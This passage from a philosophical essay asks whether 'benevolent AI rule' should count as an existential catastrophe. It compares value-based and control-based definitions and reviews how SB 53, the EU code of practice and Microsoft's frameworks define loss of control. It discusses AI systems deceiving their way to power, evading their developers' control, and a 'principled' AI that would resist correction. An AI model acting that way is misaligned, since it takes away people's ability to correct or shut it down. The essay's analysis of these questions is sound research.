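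Agreement about pandemics or hostile takeovers won't settle this choice, and the value-based definition doesn't settle it very well either. If self-government makes up a share *s* of the future's value, the handover is worth 85.5(1 − *s*), which falls below 80 when *s* is above about 6%. Ann, who puts *s* at 5%, would narrowly favour handing over power. The handover destroys more than half of the expected value only when *s* is above about 53%. People who put *s* between 6% and 53% should therefore think the handover a mistake, but with a 50% threshold they wouldn't call it an existential catastrophe. If they followed Maxipok, they would hand over power anyway, because this cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 5%. *Strong World Government* raises the same problem.

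Ann and Ben might agree to wait. Carlsmith's main concern is that people could lose control of AI systems before becoming mature enough to choose wisely among futures, including futures in which they share power. Ann can accept waiting because nobody yet has good grounds for saying 95%, and Ben can because he opposes any permanent handover. They might also agree to lend authority for ten years at a time, as long as the systems couldn't refuse to give it back. But better evidence that the systems are reliable would weaken Ann's reason but not Ben's. Stix and Maas warn of this weakness in incompletely theorized agreements. Because people skip the underlying disagreement, they may not know which future question will break the agreement.

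Developers face a related choice between building an obedient AI system, which always lets its overseers correct it or switch it off, and a principled one, with values so good that it would act well even if its overseers tried to stop it. An obedient system would help a would-be dictator as readily as an elected government, while a principled system would refuse to help the dictator, but nobody could correct it if its values turned out to be slightly wrong. Ben has a strong reason to prefer obedience, whereas Ann would compare the chances of the two kinds of failure. If both think developers can't yet reliably give a system good values, they will both choose obedience for now, though better methods could end that agreement too.

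There may be no clear moment at which anyone decides. People might keep all their formal powers but come to believe whatever AI systems tell them. Bales doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, because humans still influence civilization, but he thinks it raises similar issues. Ben would have to decide whether his definition covers it, and he might find that hard even if he and Ann agreed about every other realistic case.

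### Ventilators and the definition of death

The history of definitions of death illustrates how a harmless disagreement over a definition can later matter in practice, though the comparison proves nothing about AI.

Before hospitals had mechanical ventilators, a person whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, and their heart stopped within minutes. Doctors who defined death by heartbeat and breathing would almost always agree about who was dead with doctors who defined it by brain function. From the 1950s, ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. Doctors then had to know whether they could switch off the ventilator, and surgeons had to know whether they could remove organs for transplant.

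In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors should treat such patients as dead. A 1981 model law, which most American states adopted in some form, counts either the permanent loss of circulation and breathing or the permanent loss of all brain function as death. People still disagree. In 2013, doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead because her brain had stopped working. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law makes an exception for religious objections, and machines supported her body there for more than four years.

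Progress in AI could have a similar effect. If researchers learn to make powerful systems reliably kind, governments will have to decide whether to let those systems rule, a case that had seemed safe to ignore.

The comparison is limited because a permanent handover of power happens once, and humans can't revise their decision afterwards. Doctors met these patients one at a time, and legislators could change the law after seeing what happened. People who set priorities can put off settling the disagreement about benevolent AI rule, but they need to discuss it before the first real case.

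### When agreement is enough

Agreement on realistic cases is enough for many decisions. Someone choosing between two vaccines against a possible engineered virus doesn't need to consider benevolent AI rule, because neither vaccine makes it noticeably more or less likely.

For projects that concern AI, the funder can check whether the disagreement affects which one to choose. They estimate separately how much each project changes the chance of a hostile takeover and of benevolent AI rule, then rank the projects twice, first treating benevolent AI rule as no loss and then as a total loss. If one project ranks above another both times, it also does so for every value of *w* in between, because each score changes linearly with *w*. Ann and Ben can then fund that project without discussing self-government. Someone who thinks humanity's prospects are poor might regard benevolent AI rule as a gain,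 in which case the first ranking should count it as one.

The agreement also has to be specific. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme that requires particular safety tests with a statement that developers should act responsibly. People can sign the statement while disagreeing about everything it requires. "Reduce existential risk" is also too vague when Ann and Ben define the risk differently, since they could both give money to a fund with that aim and then each object to a different half of its grants. They would do better to agree on a list of grants.

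Nobody should use the agreement to justify an irreversible decision about the disputed case. Ann and Ben could write down in advance what would reopen their discussion, such as a proposal to give an AI system authority that no one could revoke.

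## Using different definitions for different purposes

Ann and Ben can agree on a list of grants without agreeing on a definition, but when they publish a forecast or advise a government, other people have to know what they mean. In *Existential risks: a philosophical analysis* (2019), Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, compares five definitions of existential risk and tentatively concludes that scholars should choose between them according to context. With the public, they should talk about risks of human extinction or civilizational collapse. To establish the subject as a serious field of research, they may do better to define existential risk in terms of a significant loss of expected value.

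Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, discusses a version of the standard definition in which Bostrom requires the catastrophe to be "transgenerational", meaning that it affects every possible future generation as well as people alive now. Specialists can learn this term from a diagram, but most newspaper readers would find it difficult.

The two definitions Torres recommends classify several cases differently, and a control-based definition differs from both:

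| Case | Extinction or collapse | Large loss of expected value | Permanent loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out next year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilization collapses but is sure to recover | Yes | No | No |
| A permanent human dictatorship ruins the future | No | Yes | No |
| Benevolent AI rule | No | Only if self-government is worth enough | Yes |

Under Torres's proposal, the public would never hear benevolent AI rule described as an existential risk, and researchers would count it as one only if they valued self-government very highly. This gives Ann most of what she wants. For Ben to benefit from using different definitions for different purposes, he has to find a purpose for which a definition based on control works best.

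### What each purpose demands

Defining existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value suits researchers because it lets them compare very different dangers and include ones nobody has thought of yet. They can't measure the loss directly, but they can publish their estimates and argue about them.

In public debate, people need words they already understand, such as "extinction" rather than "expected value". This is no reason to leave control out, because losing control is also easy to explain without technical terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration* demands that powerful AI systems have an off-switch, so that human operators can promptly shut them down. It also calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably.

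Legislators need conditions that an official can check, such as a voting age. They also can't wait for an existential catastrophe to happen, because there might be no courts afterward, so their laws have to apply to smaller and earlier events. Engineers can test whether a company can still switch off its own model, which makes law and engineering the most promising uses for Ben's definition.

### How laws and companies word it

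California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. It defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as evading the control of its developer or user.

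Benevolent AI rule wouldn't meet this definition if the AI systems took power without hurting anyone or damaging anything. The definition counts loss of control only if it leads to death, injury or damage, which is closer to Ann's view than to Ben's. The words "single incident" also exclude the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. California's legislators set thresholds for incidents that might happen in the next few years. The law doesn't address who should govern in the long run, so the exclusion of benevolent AI rule doesn't mean that the legislators approve of it.

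The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to Ben's definition. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists loss of control separately from risks such as cyberattacks, and describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This description sets no minimum number of deaths, and AI rulers that nobody can switch off would fit it whether they were kind or cruel. But the code sets out which risks companies should assess and reduce. It doesn't rank the possible outcomes, so it doesn't address whether kind rule would be a disaster.

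Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) uses almost the same three verbs. It defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms", so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Under this wording, the test case depends on how the AI rulers gained power, not on how they use it. AI systems that deceived their way to power would clearly qualify, whereas systems that accepted power from voters might not have undermined human control.

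Microsoft takes a firmer position in its statements about its longer-term aims. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the goal as keeping humanity in control while making faster progress on global problems. In September 2026, the company released a draft code of conduct for its models. According to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, the code's single overriding objective is that humans must keep meaningful control over AI. Microsoft isn't yet training models on the code, but it plans to publish a revised version after a public consultation and use it from 2027.

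The draft code's objective excludes benevolent AI rule because humans would have no control at all. A model that followed the code should presumably refuse permanent authority even if voters offered it. Microsoft might want this for Ben's reason, that losing control is terrible in itself, or only for Ann's reason, that nobody can yet tell a kind AI system from one that only seems kind.

An essay by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, makes the company's position harder for Ann to accept. In the version that Business & Finance published, he writes that superintelligence must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". What engineers don't know today can't by itself justify a permanent rule. Yet Suleyman presents controllable AI as the answer to whether AI improves human life and whether it clearly serves people. Benevolent AI rulers would do well on both questions and still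 break his rule. He may expect that AI systems outside human control will never serve people for long, in which case he is using control as a marker for value, and "forever" is partly a prediction about AI.

These texts suit Ben's definition better than Torres's two contexts do, but they protect the ability to shut down a model, which is narrower than the control over civilization that he wants to protect. A few operators at one company could control the Future of Life Institute's off-switch, with everyone else having no say. People might also keep every off-switch working but depend on AI so heavily that they never dared to use one. An engineer's test of control can show that a particular model still follows instructions, but Ben also wants to know whose instructions it follows and whether humanity as a whole still makes its own decisions.

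### When a number changes audience

Research on existential risk reaches people outside the field, so differences in definition can do more harm than they would if researchers, officials and journalists each kept to their own definition and their own readers. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) notes that the idea has reached a report by the UN Secretary-General, and that Boris Johnson referred to Ord and to existential risks while he was British prime minister. Scholars in the field also advise governments through think tanks. If a definition changes as the research spreads, the numbers attached to it can mislead people.

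Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. Cremer and Kemp point out that the media have repeatedly reported this as the chance of human extinction, although Ord's figure also covers unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia.

The two definitions in dispute can cause the same confusion. Suppose that Ann and Ben make exactly the same forecast for this century and, to keep things simple, ignore every danger except AI:

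| Outcome | Probability | Ann's definition | Ben's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 4% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Humans survive under AI rulers who ruin the future | 4% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Benevolent AI rule | 12% | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Humans keep control and the future goes well | 80% | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| **Chance of existential catastrophe** | | **8%** | **20%** |

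A senator asks Ann how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. "Eight percent," she says. The senator takes "existential catastrophe" to mean humans losing control, and replies, "So there's a 92% chance that we stay in charge." Ben says his estimate is 20%. "Then you think AI is far more dangerous than Ann does," says the senator.

The senator is wrong both times. Ann thinks there is only an 80% chance that humans stay in charge, and she and Ben agree on the whole forecast. A journalist who mistook Ben's figure for the chance of extinction would be even further off, since the real figure is 4%.

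Ann couldn't prevent this just by saying that her definition is value-based. Someone who shared her forecast and definition but valued self-government as highly as Ben does would also say 20%. The senator would have to know what Ann and Ben value, as well as how they define the term, to understand either number.

### Arguments that slide from one outcome to another

*Levels of Doom* describes a similar problem with arguments. Someone who mainly fears extinction may say they are arguing about existential risk, which they define as disempowerment or anything worse. That broader claim is easier to defend because any of several outcomes would make it true. The essay compares this to a motte and bailey, a medieval castle whose defenders want to live in an open yard (the bailey) but retreat to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked. Here extinction is the bailey and the broader claim is the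 motte. Listeners may accept an argument for the broader claim and come away believing that AI will probably kill everyone.

Suppose an argument convinces everybody that humans are certain to lose control to AI. If the three ways of losing control in the forecast above stay in the same proportions, the chance of extinction rises from 4% to 20%, and the chance of benevolent AI rule from 12% to 60%. The argument is important, but anyone who wants to show that extinction is likely needs another argument about what the AI systems would do with their power.

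People can also switch definitions in the other direction. A critic might argue that AI systems with even a slight concern for humans would keep some of them alive. This answers predictions of extinction, but such systems could still take permanent control. According to the essay, objections like this are irrelevant to anyone who thinks disempowerment alone would be about as serious as extinction. The essay also describes enthusiasts who want superintelligence for its own sake but defend it in public as a source of abundance and stability. People on both sides therefore use the claim that is easier to defend, perhaps without noticing.

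The essay recommends that campaigners who want to stop AI from killing everyone talk only about extinction. Some people don't think disempowerment is bad, and some doubt that even a good future could avoid it. This is sensible advice for a campaign that needs broad support, but it doesn't help Ben, because the campaign would leave out the outcome he most wants to discuss.

### The values inside an abstract definition

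Cremer and Kemp worry more about the people who write definitions than about the people who misread them. They observe that in Bostrom's 2013 definition, Ord's, and the one by Cotton-Barratt and Ord, the tragedy is the loss of future value rather than the suffering or death of people alive now. Bostrom at least makes his values visible, because his types of existential catastrophe depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity. A reader can therefore object that a billion years of fair and sustainable life with little new technology shouldn't share a label with nuclear extinction.

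The other two definitions leave "potential" and "value" open, which seems more neutral. Cremer and Kemp think this can make things worse, because researchers then fill in their own values, sometimes without realizing it. Their example is an unrecovered collapse, which they describe as a permanent return to life without agriculture. Ord counts this as an existential catastrophe, but Cremer and Kemp don't think he explains why people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree.

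Ord proposes postponing disagreements about humanity's potential. He thinks humanity should first reduce existential risk to a very low level, and then hold a *Long Reflection*, a patient collective discussion about what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell whether the risk is low without knowing what would count as destroying our potential, which the discussion is meant to decide. They grant that there is a reasonable reply for some dangers, such as nuclear winter, which almost everyone wants to avoid.

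That reply doesn't cover benevolent AI rule, because some people would welcome it. A government that classed it as a catastrophe before the Long Reflection would prejudge one of the main questions. Still, refusing a permanent handover seems to prejudge less than accepting one, because people who refuse can change their minds. Cremer and Kemp would probably object to Ord relying heavily on this argument, because they suspect that anyone who wants to keep options open really means the morally valuable options, and so has to decide which ones those are. Keeping humans in charge could also be dangerous enough to end the Long Reflection early.

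A control-based definition is more explicit about the value it places on human control. But it leaves another value judgment implicit, because "human" doesn't specify which humans. Cremer and Kemp warn that it is very risky to give a tiny minority privileged influence over the fate of the species. A control-based definition doesn't cover that danger unless it has an extra clause for human dictatorships. Without one, a company could fulfill a promise to keep humans in control by keeping its own executives in control.

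### Saying which outcome is meant

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four fields. One would estimate the risk of human extinction, and another the risk of global catastrophes, which most definitions identify by a large loss of life. The other two would be *extinction ethics*, the study of how bad extinction is, and *existential ethics*, the study of different kinds of society and what they mean for humanity's potential. People could then study how likely extinction is without first agreeing about the ideal future.

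This division would make clear that Ann and Ben's dispute belongs to existential ethics. But neither of the fields that estimate risks would cover the chance of benevolent AI rule, in which nobody has to die. Governments would want to know that chance whether or not they thought such rule was bad. Someone would have to add a field for permanent loss of control, however it came about.

"Disempowerment" can't simply replace "existential catastrophe", because people misunderstand it just as easily, as Barnett's exchange with Dung showed. *Levels of Doom* notes that many people already feel both disempowered and fine. It distinguishes a good future from disempowerment by whether people are free to become far more capable than they are now, with no fixed limit on how much they can matter in the long run. By that standard, benevolent AI rule seems to count as disempowerment however happy people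 are, since they can never become powerful enough to remove the rulers. So Ben should describe this outcome as "humans permanently lose control but live well", which is clumsy but hard to misunderstand.

A forecaster should also specify the date at which to judge the outcome. *Levels of Doom* points out that forecasts of "doom" often don't include one. AI rulers might be kind in 2100 and cruel in 3100, and without a specified date, a forecast for this century could count them as either.

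Giving up the shared term would have drawbacks. If researchers tracked only extinction and loss of control to AI, they would overlook the totalitarian regime in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example and any permanent disaster that nobody has named yet. A general term prompts them to look for such cases. It also helps people with different values work together. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide the history of existential risk studies into three waves, the first built on a transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview and the second on longtermism. The field kept its central term through that change, and a stricter vocabulary might have split the field each time its members' values changed.

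Researchers could therefore keep "existential catastrophe" as the name of the subject and stop using it to report results. Conferences and institutes can use "existential risk" in their names without misleading anyone about a probability. People writing forecasts, arguments or laws can name the particular outcome instead.

A funder who has to compare AI with pandemics still needs a single figure, but can calculate one from the separate probabilities. In the forecast above, extinction and ruinous AI rule together have a probability of 8%, and benevolent AI rule has a probability of 12%. Suppose the first two destroy all of the future's value, while benevolent AI rule destroys 14.5% of it by Ann's weights and 64% by Ben's, as in the earlier illustration. The expected loss is then 8 + 12 × 0.145, or about 9.7% of the future's value, for Ann, and 8 + 12 × 0.64, or about 15.7%, for Ben. Someone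 who knew only the 8% or the 20% couldn't work out either figure.
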